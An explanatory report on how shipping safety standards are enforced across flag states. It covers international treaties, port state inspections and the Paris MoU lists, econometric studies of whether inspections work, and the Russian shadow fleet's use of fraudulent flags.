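Minimum safety rules began with countries that could deny access to a valuable market. In the 1870s the British politician Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against overloaded ships, and an 1890 law required Britain to enforce load lines, the hull marks that show how deep a ship may safely sit in the water. Halewood and Hopcraft (2024), in *Security at sea, cyber space, and the governance of the global commons*, explain that Britain could accept foreign load lines if it judged them equivalent to its own. Britain dominated merchant shipping, so its rules influenced other countries' standards. After German rules diverged from Britain's in the early twentieth century, the two governments met in Hamburg in 1907 to look for a solution.

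International treaties gradually took over this role. The sinking of the *Titanic* led to the first convention on the safety of life at sea in 1914, and a 1954 convention dealt with oil pollution. The IMO now oversees the main treaties: SOLAS (1974) covers ships' construction and safety equipment, MARPOL (1973, amended in 1978) covers pollution, and STCW (1978) covers the training and certification of crews. Allen's *Revisiting the Thames Formula* describes how governments made these treaties easier to update. A technical amendment takes effect automatically unless a set fraction of member states, typically a third, objects, so one reluctant registry cannot hold up a new rule by doing nothing.

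A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a registry could still try to win business by staying out. MARPOL, STCW and a 1978 protocol to SOLAS remove that advantage by requiring member states to treat non-members' ships no more favourably than members' ships.

1. Suppose meeting the treaty costs the tanker's owner 200,000 a year, and member states apply the treaty only to one another's ships. By moving to a non-member's flag, the owner saves 200,000 and can still trade everywhere. The non-member gains a customer, and other registries have a reason to leave the treaty.
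2. Under the clause, member states apply the same requirements to every ship in their ports. The tanker needs the equipment whichever flag it flies, so the saving disappears.
3. A member's ship carries certificates issued under the treaty, and an inspector who finds them in order can often stop there. A non-member's ship has no such certificates, so the inspector has to examine the ship itself. If this delays the tanker by half a day at each of ten calls a year, and a day costs 20,000, the non-member's flag costs the owner an extra 100,000.
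4. The non-member now loses customers until it joins. Joining is cheap, because any of its ships that use members' ports already comply.
5. Each state that joins also applies the treaty in its own ports, which leaves fewer places where a ship below the standard can trade.

Unlike the genuine link and the 1986 convention, this clause does not depend on the consent of the states being restrained, because it changes what a flag is worth to the shipowner. By the mid-1980s Panama and Liberia had joined the main safety and pollution treaties, although Panama had not yet ratified the one on training. Liberia had started its own inspection service in 1971, and by 1982 the service employed over 200 inspectors in more than 150 ports.

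The clause has two limits. A ship that trades only between non-members' ports keeps the whole 200,000, and an owner can ignore the treaty under any flag if members' ports rarely inspect ships.

### Audits of the flag states

Even a state that joins every treaty may fail to enforce them. Flag states have the main duty to apply the rules and police their own ships. Allen calls this arrangement the "Thames Formula" and argues that it is the system's weak link, because some flag states are unable or unwilling to do the job. Halewood and Hopcraft note that commercial interests have a larger role in the IMO's work than is usual in the regulation of other industries. This helps the IMO get technical information, but it also gives the regulated companies influence over the rules.

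In response, the IMO's member states adopted a voluntary audit scheme in 2005. A state could invite auditors to check whether it had put the treaties into national law and had enough qualified staff to supervise its fleet. Because the weakest administrations had the least reason to volunteer, the members amended the treaties to make audits compulsory from January 2016.

A state must now accept an audit and draw up a plan to correct the failures it reveals. The IMO cannot make the state hire more surveyors, fine it for missing its own deadlines or remove ships from its register. An audit examines a state's administration rather than its ships, so a state can have adequate laws and offices while some of its ships are in poor condition. Audits mainly help willing governments improve and show others where the problems are. Finding and stopping a dangerous ship remains the job of its flag state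 and the ports it visits.

### How an oil spill widened port inspections

On 16 March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tons of crude oil. The spill damaged tourism and fishing, and France, which had to pay for a huge clean-up, became a stronger opponent of open registries.

European governments had the idea of inspecting foreign ships together before the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground. In 1976, the Netherlands brought together officials from eight countries to discuss substandard ships, which the Dutch considered both dangerous and unfair competition for well-run ones. The eight countries signed an agreement in The Hague on 2 March 1978, two weeks before the wreck. It dealt mainly with the working and living conditions set out in a 1976 ILO convention.

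After the spill, the public demanded much more. Fourteen countries signed the broader Paris Memorandum of Understanding on 26 January 1982. It covered load lines, safety, pollution, crew training, collision prevention and the ILO convention. Each authority promised that within three years it would inspect a number of ships equal to a quarter of the individual foreign ships calling at its ports.

A joint agreement mattered because ports compete too. If Rotterdam had inspected strictly while Antwerp did not, some ships would have gone to Antwerp, and the Dutch would have lost cargo without making the North Sea much safer. The agreement made it harder for ships to avoid inspection by using a neighbouring port. It also helped put the "no more favourable treatment" clause into practice, since inspectors from 14 countries were now checking ships of every flag.

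The Paris agreement was easier to reach than a ban on open registries because it didn't need the registries' approval. The participating countries also had a strong interest in safety because oil from a wreck might reach their coasts.

### Unions, insurers and oil companies

Private organisations can also raise the cost of using a cheap flag. The International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned against flags of convenience since the late 1940s. It can ask dockers to refuse to load or unload a ship until the owner signs an agreement on pay and conditions, and a delay in port quickly costs the owner more than a wage rise would. But this works only where dockers are willing and legally free to act. The Dutch supreme court ruled against such boycotts in 1960, and the United States Supreme Court decided in 1963 that American labour law did not cover the crews of foreign ships. The federation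 has been more successful in Scandinavia and Britain.

The federation also opposed second registers. According to Bemfeld, it classed the German one as a flag of convenience, but not the Danish or Norwegian ones. A flag's status therefore depends partly on whether shipowners reach agreements with the unions, not only on whether the flag admits foreign owners.

Insurers usually require a certificate from a recognised classification society before they cover a ship. Since the owner pays the society and can switch to another, societies could compete by being lenient, as registries might. The leading societies try to prevent this by passing a ship's record to the new society, so that the owner cannot avoid overdue repairs by switching.

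Oil companies have their own reason to be careful about which tankers they hire, because a spill can damage their reputation. In 1993 their marine association started a shared database of tanker inspections. When one company inspects a tanker, others can read the report, so a tanker in bad condition may lose several customers at once.

These checks have failed badly at times. The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker carrying more than 31,000 tons of heavy fuel oil, broke up off France in 1999, and the 26-year-old *Prestige*, carrying about 77,000 tons of oil, broke in two off Spain in 2002. Allen recounts that the *Erika* flew Malta's flag and had certificates from an Italian classification society, while the *Prestige* flew the flag of the Bahamas and had certificates from an American one. French courts later held both the Italian society and Total, the French company that had chartered the *Erika*,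 criminally liable for the pollution, which gave charterers and surveyors a stronger reason to inspect old tankers closely.

### Did standards meet in the middle?

In *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist DeSombre (2006) concludes that competition between registries led to a race to the middle. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat when they created second registers. She agrees that weak rules save owners money and attract ships, but finds that excluding substandard ships from the benefits of world trade can cancel this advantage. Her evidence comes from the decisions of states and shipowners, and from attempts to exclude ships through port inspections, union boycotts and trade restrictions. Under these restrictions, importing countries refuse goods, such as fish, obtained in breach of an international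 agreement.

The history of safety rules largely supports her. Comyn chose Panama in 1922 partly because of its lenient inspections, but sixty years later Panama belonged to most of the main safety treaties, and inspectors in fourteen European countries could enforce those treaties on its ships. Competition also clearly led stricter countries to relax their rules. Norway and Germany loosened their crew rules only after losing ships to other registries.

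The lowest standards can fall even while the large registries hold a middle position. Bemfeld cites DeSombre's earlier finding that open registries specialise, adopting the standards that suit the ships they want to attract. Bemfeld also cites Alderton and Winchester, who found large differences between established and newer open registries and accused the newer ones of a race to the bottom. Owners that need access to strict ports can use the better open registries, while new registries compete for the ships the better ones no longer want.

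Labour costs and taxes followed a different course from safety. Montero Llácer reported in the early 2000s that crews could cost two to four times as much under a typical northern European national register as under an open one. Second registers let owners keep a European flag without paying European wages to the whole crew. Cheaper labour doesn't always mean worse treatment. A Filipino sailor on a Norwegian ship may earn more than at home, although a Norwegian sailor may lose a job. But on pay, the traditional states moved much further towards the open registries than the reverse.

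One reason for the difference is that a port state suffers directly from an oil spill but not from a foreign sailor's low wage. Governments have extended the minimum rules to some working conditions. The Maritime Labour Convention, which took effect in 2013, has its own "no more favourable treatment" clause, and inspectors can check whether crews get enough rest, decent accommodation and the pay set in their contracts. The convention recommends a minimum wage but does not require one.

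There was no comparable minimum for taxes, and ports had no reason to stop a ship because its owner paid low taxes. The Netherlands Antilles had attracted Dutch ships with low taxes and flexible crew rules. The Netherlands won them back by replacing its ordinary profits tax for shipping companies with a lighter one based on the size of their ships. Bemfeld describes how so many owners returned to the Dutch flag that the Antilles register almost had to close.

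## Statistical studies of flags and port inspections

### From risk profile to detention

Ports can't inspect every ship that calls, so the countries in the Paris agreement (the Paris MoU) rank ships by risk. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) describes how they calculate the score. It depends on the ship's type, whether it is more than 12 years old, and the records of its flag, its managing company and the classification society that certifies it. It also depends on the ship's deficiencies (defects inspectors recorded) and detentions over the past 36 months. A ship that scores five points or more is high-risk.

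A ship's risk profile determines when its next inspection is due. A port must inspect a high-risk ship once six months have passed since its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. It may also inspect somewhat earlier. Over six years, a ship that trades regularly with Europe can therefore expect about 12 inspections if it is high-risk, six if it is standard-risk and two if it is low-risk.

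An inspector first checks the ship's certificates, its general condition and hygiene, and any defects left from the last visit. The inspector then carries out a more detailed inspection if there are clear grounds to think that the ship, its equipment or its crew fall well short of the rules. Some ships get an expanded inspection, which covers 14 areas of risk. Graziano and colleagues studied 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015, of which 31% stopped at the initial stage, 54% were more detailed and 15% were expanded. Inspectors detained 5% of the ships that had a more detailed inspection and 5% of those that had an expanded one.

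The Paris MoU countries can ban a ship from their ports if they detain it repeatedly. They imposed 45 bans between 2023 and 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to the agreed repair yard, and one for leaving port while detained. *Ranking Flag States from Best to Worst* (Schuler, 2021) mentions a ship they banned earlier, the *Skylark 1*, which was flying the flag of Comoros and had previously flown Palau's. Both flags are now on the Paris MoU's black list.

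### The formula behind the lists

Each year the Paris MoU sorts flags into a white, a grey and a black list, according to how often its members detained each flag's ships over the previous three years. It leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the formula for the two limits:

black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

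N is the number of inspections. The norm, p, is the detention rate that the Paris MoU allows, currently 7%. The value of z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty, and the 0.5 adjusts for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. For a flag with 1,000 inspections, the calculation runs as follows:

1. At the 7% norm, the flag would have 1,000 × 0.07 = 70 detentions.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number would typically stray from 70 by chance, is √(70 × 0.93), or about 8.1.
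3. Multiplying 8.1 by 1.645 and adding 0.5 gives a margin of about 13.8.
4. The limits are therefore about 56 and 84. A flag with 56 detentions or fewer is white, one with 84 or more is black, and one in between is grey.

The margin makes it harder for small flags to reach the white list. India is on the grey list with one detention in 45 inspections, a rate of 2.2%. Panama is on the white list despite a higher rate of 5.9%, because its 5,731 inspections are enough to show that its rate is very probably below 7%. India's 45 inspections are too few to show this.

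The norm is also lenient. Members detained ships in about 4% of inspections from 2023 to 2025, so a flag can have a worse than average detention rate and still be on the white list, as Panama is. If the norm were 4%, the formula would keep the Marshall Islands on the white list but move Liberia to the grey list and Panama to the black list. The Paris MoU plans to change its method in July 2027, and the Tokyo MOU, its Asia-Pacific counterpart, will adopt a matching method in January 2028.

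The table shows some of the 69 flags on the current lists, which are based on inspections from 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Place | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3 | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 21 | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Liberia | 29 | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 36 | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
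| South Korea | 41 | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 67 | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 69 | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries accounted for about 35% of inspections and 39% of detentions, so their ships were detained only slightly more often than average. The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions. Most owners who use an open registry have therefore not chosen one of the worst flags, which fits DeSombre's race to the middle.

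### What a listing is worth to an owner

A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. All 40 flags currently on the white list have been audited. If a flag slips to the grey list, its low-risk ships become standard-risk, and ports must inspect them every 12 months instead of every 36. A careful owner can therefore face more frequent inspections because of defects on other ships under the same flag.

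Each inspection takes the crew's time and carries some risk of detention. Survitec's *In-port detentions* (2026), a paper from a company that sells fire and survival equipment, puts the cost of hiring a medium-sized general cargo ship at $10,000 to $18,000 a day. At that rate, a typical five-day detention would cost $50,000 to $90,000 in lost hire, before repairs and port fees.

This gives a registry a commercial reason to turn away bad ships. Panama had 338 detentions over three years, against a white-list limit of 369. About one more detention a month would have made all its ships ineligible for low-risk status. Registries and shipowners also use the list as advertising. When Cyprus ranked 22nd this year, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus retains position on Paris MoU White List* (2026) reported that a shipowners' association praised the flag's "exceptional quality and performance". The industry's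 own guide for owners, *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025 2026* (2026), draws on inspection records from the Paris MoU, the Tokyo MOU and the United States Coast Guard.

The incentive is weaker for an old ship with several recent detentions. Such a ship may be high-risk under any flag, so its owner loses little by choosing a black-listed one, and a registry already far down the black list loses little by accepting it. The lists therefore maintain standards mainly among ships that could qualify as low-risk.

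### Whether inspections make ships safer

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They looked at 874 repeat inspections to see whether ships improved after an inspection, and found that the number of deficiencies was 63% lower at the next one.

Some of that fall could have happened without any lasting improvement. Suppose a ship usually has four visible defects, but the number varies between two and six from visit to visit. If inspectors pick ships that look neglected, they will tend to inspect this one when it has six. The next inspection will typically find four, a third fewer, even if the owner has changed nothing. The comparison also leaves out ships that never returned for a second inspection, including any whose owners responded to the first by avoiding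 Swedish ports.

Fewer recorded defects don't necessarily mean fewer accidents either. In *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes*, Franses and Knapp (2007) combined 183,819 inspections over six years with three sets of accident records. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with each factor while holding the others constant. They found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious accidents, which include the loss of a ship or a life, but not on serious or less serious ones. This supports inspections, since very serious accidents matter most. But if inspections made ships safer in general, we would expect some effect on lesser accidents too, unless the records of those are too patchy to show it.

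*Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008) found that whether a ship had been detained and how long it had gone between inspections mostly made no significant difference to its chance of an accident. Inspections in South America, the Indian Ocean region and Australia were associated with a larger fall in the probability of an accident than those in northern Europe, North America or the Caribbean. Knapp and Franses attributed the weak results to poor coordination, because several authorities may inspect the same ship within a short time, and the later visits then add little.

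These studies also have to account for ports deliberately choosing risky ships to inspect. Suppose neglected ships have a 4% chance of an accident each year and well-kept ships have a 1% chance. Ports inspect only the neglected ships, and inspection halves their risk to 2%. The inspected ships will still have twice the accident rate of the others, so a simple comparison would suggest that inspections are harmful. Researchers can correct for a ship's age, type and flag, which are on record, but it is harder to correct for a tired crew or an owner who postpones repairs, both of which an inspector may notice.

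Selection also distorts detention rates. Imagine a port with 100 neglected ships, of which inspectors would detain 20%, and 900 well-kept ships, of which they would detain 2%. If they inspect 200 ships at random, they will detain about 3.8%. If they inspect all 100 neglected ships and 100 of the others, they will detain 11%. The ships are the same in both cases, so a rising detention rate can mean that inspectors have become better at finding neglected ships.

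The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can observe the same shipping industry without inspections. Much of the value of inspections may come from owners who make repairs before arrival because a port might inspect. Comparing inspected ships with uninspected ones misses this benefit, because the uninspected ships may have been repaired for the same reason. Even an experiment that assigned inspections at random would measure only the effect of one more inspection, since every owner in it would know that inspections exist.

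The Tokyo MOU is more confident, saying that the fall in the region's accident rate and that rate's strong correlation with the detention rate have proved that the inspection system works (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But better navigation equipment and newer ship designs could also have reduced accidents over the same years, and there is no comparable region without inspections that would help separate the causes.

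### Differences between ports

A flag's place on the list depends partly on who inspects its ships, though researchers disagree about how much. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, estimated how much each factor contributes to detention. A ship's age accounted for 40%, the organisation that certified it for 31% and the place of inspection for 17%. They concluded that some authorities detain more ships than others mainly because worse ships call at their ports.

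Knapp and Franses used a larger set of inspections and reached a different conclusion. Graziano and colleagues report that Knapp and Franses found differences between port authorities even after accounting for ship features such as age, type and flag. The odds of detention in Knapp and Franses's data depended on the port state and how it treated deficiencies. They suggested that port authorities have different philosophies about when to detain ships.

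Graziano and colleagues then tested this within the European Union and its close trading partners, where a binding directive requires every country to follow the same procedure. Countries still differed significantly in how often they found a deficiency or detained a ship. The number of inspectors on board correlated with the number of deficiencies and detentions. Inspectors' professional backgrounds also seemed to affect which kinds of deficiency they found, though less consistently.

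If ports still differ in strictness despite common rules and shared training, an owner can gain by sending a substandard ship to the more lenient ones. These differences also make the lists less fair, because a flag whose ships mostly visit strict ports will rank lower than one whose equally good ships visit lenient ports.

### How owners respond to inspections and costs

Since the flag affects a ship's risk profile, an owner might change it to avoid inspections. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. They jointly estimated a ship's chances of changing its flag and its classification society, because owners may do both at once. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change, and so were ships that had changed before.

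This is some of the best evidence that the worst customers move most. It doesn't show that they move to the laxest flag, because an owner who wants fewer inspections would do better under a white-listed flag, if one will accept the ship. It also doesn't prove that inspections caused the moves, because neglected ships may change owners more often, and a new owner often picks a new flag.

*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) examines another way shipowners limit their liability, which is to place each ship in a separate subsidiary. By 2020, about 90% of the companies registered as shipowners worldwide were single-ship subsidiaries. This helps shield the parent company's other ships and assets if one ship causes costly damage. Oil spill victims can still get compensation, because treaties generally require shipowners to carry insurance and let victims claim directly against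 the insurer.

Vuillemey followed 1,715 ships of more than 50,000 gross tons from construction until they were scrapped or lost between 2000 and 2019. Ships were significantly more likely to move to a new subsidiary in the three months after a detention. Vuillemey attributes this to the detention alerting the parent company to damage it might have to pay for. Detention could therefore lead an owner to limit its liability as well as repair the ship, which weakens the pressure liability rules put on the parent company.

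Costs also influenced the choice of flag. Owners were more likely to adopt flags of convenience when freight rates, the prices charged for carrying cargo, were low. After a company lost a ship at sea, it became more likely to change the flags of its other ships within three months. Vuillemey treats the loss as a sudden financial shock that forces the company to save money. This is plausible, but a lost ship could also prompt a change of flag by raising the company's insurance premiums or drawing the attention of its home government.

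The use of these flags also grew among ships that stayed with the same owner, so a changing mix of ships and companies can't explain the growth. Vuillemey's results are strong evidence that owners change flags to save money, which is part of the race-to-the-bottom claim. They are weaker evidence about safety standards, because the flags of convenience in the study include Panama and Liberia, both now on the white list. The study also leaves out smaller ships, including many general cargo ships, a type with one of the highest detention rates in Europe.

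Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos (2026), in *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance*, compared monthly detention rates in the Paris and Tokyo regions from 2010 to 2021 with indexes of freight rates. Detentions rose after freight rates had been high, and freight rates rose after detentions had been high. The first result could mean that owners postpone maintenance or keep old ships in service when every day at sea is profitable. The second could arise because detained ships can't carry cargo, though few ships are detained at any one time.

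These results warrant caution because they come from regional totals, which can't show what any individual owner did. Some of the series also drift over time, and two drifting series can appear related when they are not. The Tokyo data also look incomplete. The study's average detention rate is 2.2%, but the Tokyo MOU's own annual rates from 2015 to 2021 never fell below 2.3% and were usually about 3%. Both could be right only if the rate from 2010 to 2014 averaged about 1%.

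Vuillemey links low freight rates to the use of cheaper flags, while Kokosalakis and colleagues link high freight rates to more detentions. The two findings are compatible, because an owner can save on running costs by changing flag in a slump and earn more by skipping a week in the repair yard in a boom. If both are right, neither high nor low freight rates reliably raise standards.

### The reported 70% rise in detentions

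Survitec reports that detentions worldwide rose by about 70% between 2021 and 2025 while inspections stayed at around 75,000 a year. The Maritime Executive repeated the claim in *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. Elsewhere in its paper, however, Survitec says that inspections levelled off only in 2023. Survitec sells inspection and maintenance services that help owners avoid detention, so it benefits if owners worry about being detained.

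The inspection authorities' own reports are less alarming. The table combines figures from the Paris MoU with those in the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Survitec says these two regions account for over 80% of all inspections and detentions.

| Year | Paris detentions | Paris rate | Tokyo detentions | Tokyo rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
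| 2016 | 691 | 3.87% | 1,090 | 3.44% | 3.60% |
| 2019 | 536 | 2.99% | 983 | 3.13% | 3.08% |
| 2021 | 538 | 3.49% | 526 | 2.31% | 2.79% |
| 2023 | 647 | 3.86% | 1,334 | 4.32% | 4.16% |
| 2025 | 688 | 4.18% | 1,255 | 3.53% | 3.74% |

Detentions in the two regions together rose by 83% between 2021 and 2025, so the reported increase is real. But inspections also rose after falling during the pandemic. In the Tokyo region they went from 22,732 in 2021 to a record 35,546 in 2025. Compared with 2019, the last year before the pandemic, detentions in 2025 were up by 28% and the combined detention rate by about a fifth. The 2025 rate was only slightly higher than the 2016 rate.

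The Tokyo rate has fallen since 2023, while the Paris rate rose in both 2024 and 2025. The Paris MoU found no particular type of defect behind the increase and warned that it may indicate declining standards. The Tokyo MOU is concerned about poor maintenance, because inspectors have found more and more problems with hulls, watertight fittings, emergency systems and engines.

Survitec attributes the increase partly to the age of the world's ships, since the share that are at least 25 years old grew from 36% in 2014 to 44% in 2024. In the European sample that Graziano and colleagues studied, inspectors detained 0.9% of ships up to five years old and 8.5% of those over 30. A rough calculation from that sample suggests a detention rate of about 7% for ships over 25 and 2.5% for the rest. Shifting 8% of inspections from the younger group to the older one would raise the overall rate by less than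 0.4 percentage points. Ageing over the whole decade would explain only part of the increase since 2021.

Other regions differ even more. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026), inspectors carried out 8,999 safety examinations in 2025 and detained 77 ships. Their annual detention rate fell from 0.94% to 0.85%. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 6.78% for the Black Sea region, the highest since 2007. Many ships calling there are general cargo ships and bulk carriers over 25 years old. The Black Sea authorities also carried out 11.6% more inspections than in 2024, which would raise the global detention rate even if no ship had got worse.

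## The shadow fleet and fraudulent flags

Port inspections can raise standards only on ships that stop at the ports. The clearest recent failure of shipping's minimum standards involves the several hundred tankers that have carried Russian oil since 2022. They often pass Europe's coasts without stopping, and some have had no valid flag or insurance.

### Why the fleet grew, and how large it is

A shadow fleet is a group of ships that trade outside the usual oversight, most often to evade sanctions. The typical ship is an old tanker with a hidden owner and doubtful insurance. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Iran and North Korea have used such fleets for 15 to 20 years. Russia's fleet grew quickly after the Group of Seven (G7) rich countries and their allies capped the price of Russian crude oil in December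 2022.

Because the G7 could not make India or China pay less for Russian crude, it barred its own shipping companies and insurers from handling any sold above the cap, initially $60 a barrel. Most of the world's tankers relied on Western insurance, so an exporter who wanted the full price needed ships that could operate without it.

Suppose a tanker carries 700,000 barrels and buyers will pay $70 a barrel. Ignoring the cap earns the seller an extra $7 million on one voyage. If the seller passes a tenth of that, $700,000, to the shipowner, the owner gains more than seven times the hire lost in a typical detention. Even an owner who expected to be detained on every voyage might accept.

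Estimates of the fleet's size range from about 340 ships to more than 1,000, mainly because they count different things. *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations* (Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues, 2026) counts tankers that exported Russian oil in a given quarter and had no verified Western insurance. There were 148 in the second quarter of 2022, 215 in the quarter when the cap began, 398 at the peak in early 2024 and 342 in early 2026. *Flags of inconvenience*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), uses a list of 590 ships because it covers 21 months of trade. The British government estimates more than 700, according to Cook's *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*. The data company Windward counts over a thousand vessels under Western sanctions, according to USM's *“Shadow Fleet” Tankers are Increasingly Flying the Russian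 Flag*, but a sanctions list can include ships that lie idle or carry other countries' oil. The lowest estimate, about 340, is probably the best guide to how many ships are moving Russian oil at any one time.

### From one flag to the next

When a register expels a ship, the owner can look for a more lenient register. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly accepted them. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran Gabon's register. In CREA's report, Raghunandan and Wickenden (2025) identified six registers that had never flagged a Russian oil tanker before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but together had 162 shadow vessels by September 2025.

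The large open registries, by contrast, became stricter. Panama and Liberia had taken many of these ships when the price cap began, but Panama later tightened its rules and announced it would no longer accept tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. Panama added 24 shadow vessels in the first nine months of 2025, 63% fewer than a year earlier.

Some small registers also gave up the business under diplomatic pressure, and they may have had little to lose. The Cook Islands had one of the fastest-growing registers in 2024, yet expected to earn only about NZ$66,000 a year from it. By April 2026 its government supported stronger registration standards, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration's *Cook Islands Supports Stronger Global Standards on Ship Registration* (2026).

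Many ships changed flags repeatedly as registers expelled them. Raghunandan and Wickenden found 85 vessels that had changed flag at least twice within six months of coming under sanctions. Petrenko and colleagues found that 20 of the 82 tankers that exported oil under the Russian flag in early 2026 had changed flag six or more times since 2022, including one with nine changes. Researchers can follow such a ship because its IMO number stays the same when its name and flag change.

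Other ships sail under a flag that no country has granted them. According to the IMO, a ship may keep flying a flag after its registration ends, use papers from a fake registry with a convincing website, or broadcast false identity data over the radio system that ships use to report their positions. The number of shadow vessels under false flags rose from 15 in December 2024 to 90 in September 2025. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, so if the ship spills oil, the coastal state may have to pay for the clean-up.

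This increase happened partly because the earlier pressure worked. Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia’s Shadow Fleet* reports that more than 300 tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian, Venezuelan or Russian oil turned to fraudulent flags in 2025, as Gabon, Comoros, Gambia and other lenient registers removed sanctioned ships.

Losing its flag may do little to stop a tanker from trading. In April 2025 Estonia detained a tanker called the *Kiwala* because Djibouti, whose flag it was flying, said it was not on the register. By the autumn the ship had been renamed the *Boracay* and was falsely flying the flag of Benin. The French navy detained it off Saint-Nazaire, and a court later sentenced its captain in absentia to a year in prison. The ship still delivered its cargo to India's Vadinar refinery, which is under European Union sanctions. Maritimes Crimes' *Russia* (2026) records that it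 reappeared in January 2026 as the *Phoenix*, registered in the Russian port of Sochi.

The ship could keep working because one port would load it and another would unload it. Many of the countries that buy Russian oil do not clearly recognise European or British sanctions on ships. About 30% of the Russian crude that sanctioned vessels carried in the first three quarters of 2025 left from Baltic ports. Those vessels passed through the Danish Straits and the English Channel but did not need to enter a Danish or British port.

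### Boardings at sea and the return to the Russian flag

Coastal states responded by checking ships at sea. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship's crew board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if they have good reason, such as a false flag, to suspect that the ship has no nationality.

In the first half of 2026, authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters, according to *CREA*, a Maritime Executive article on the think tank's newer findings. The number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June. Over the 18 months to June, 107 vessels joined Russia's register, and 93 of them were already under sanctions. Petrenko and colleagues think the boardings and the diplomacy that closed other registers drove ships to Russia's.

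The boardings probably affected which flags the shadow fleet flew more than how much oil it exported. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of the fleet's oil carried under the Russian flag rose from 5.4% to 19.5%, while its total exports fell by only about 4%, from 301 to 289 million barrels.

*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes a valid Russian flag as both a loss and a gain for Europe, because it removes the legal ground used for every successful boarding so far but makes Russia responsible for ships it used to disown. That responsibility has meant little in practice. When the *Arctic Metagaz*, a gas carrier on the Russian register, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean in March 2026, Russia organised no salvage and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it.

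Russia may also become more selective. Its register took in 25 shadow vessels in December 2025 but only three in June 2026. CREA links the fall mainly to a draft decree that would limit the age of ships Russia accepts. If Russia adopts the decree, the oldest tankers may have to go back to false flags.

EU naval missions have continued to board ships, and have done so further from Europe. They had carried out six boardings by the end of August, according to Schuler's *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). On 13 November they boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean. Tracking sites listed it under Zimbabwe's flag, but The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that the EU found the flag false and let the ship continue. On 1 December Spanish forces boarded the *Soufia 1* about 129 kilometres south of Oman, which FleetLeaks' *European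 Force Boards Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker Off Oman* (2026) calls the first such operation in the Middle East. They found the ship empty and without a valid flag, and the EU released it, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

These boardings make detection more likely, but releasing the ship keeps the penalty close to zero. The French detention kept the *Boracay* out of work for two months, which is a more serious loss.

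### The IMO's survey and its voluntary guidelines

The IMO had known about fraudulent flags since at least 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the organization's Legal Committee that about 73 vessels were using the Congolese flag fraudulently and that illegal fishing was taking place in Congolese waters. In 2022 the committee set up a study group, which sent out a questionnaire on fraudulent registration and fraudulent registries.

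Lloyd's List's *Abuse of IMO vessel-numbering scheme and falsely flagged ships continues, committee hears* reports that fewer than 14% of member states had answered by the time of the interim report. The IMO has about 175 members, so at most two dozen governments answered. So few responses are weak evidence of how common the fraud was, especially since a government that doesn't check who uses its flag may not know about the misuse. The low response does suggest that few governments considered the matter urgent. The committee also heard that the IMO had mistakenly issued identification numbers to companies falsely claiming to be registered in Georgia. Those companies had links to ten tankers in the sanctioned oil trade.

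The group delivered its final report in April 2024, and in March 2025 the committee decided to write guidelines on ship registration by 2027. The problem grew faster than the committee's response. Before the committee met in April 2026, the IMO's staff counted 529 falsely flagged ships, 356 of which had no classification society to certify their condition, according to *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* from the Company of Master Mariners of Australia.

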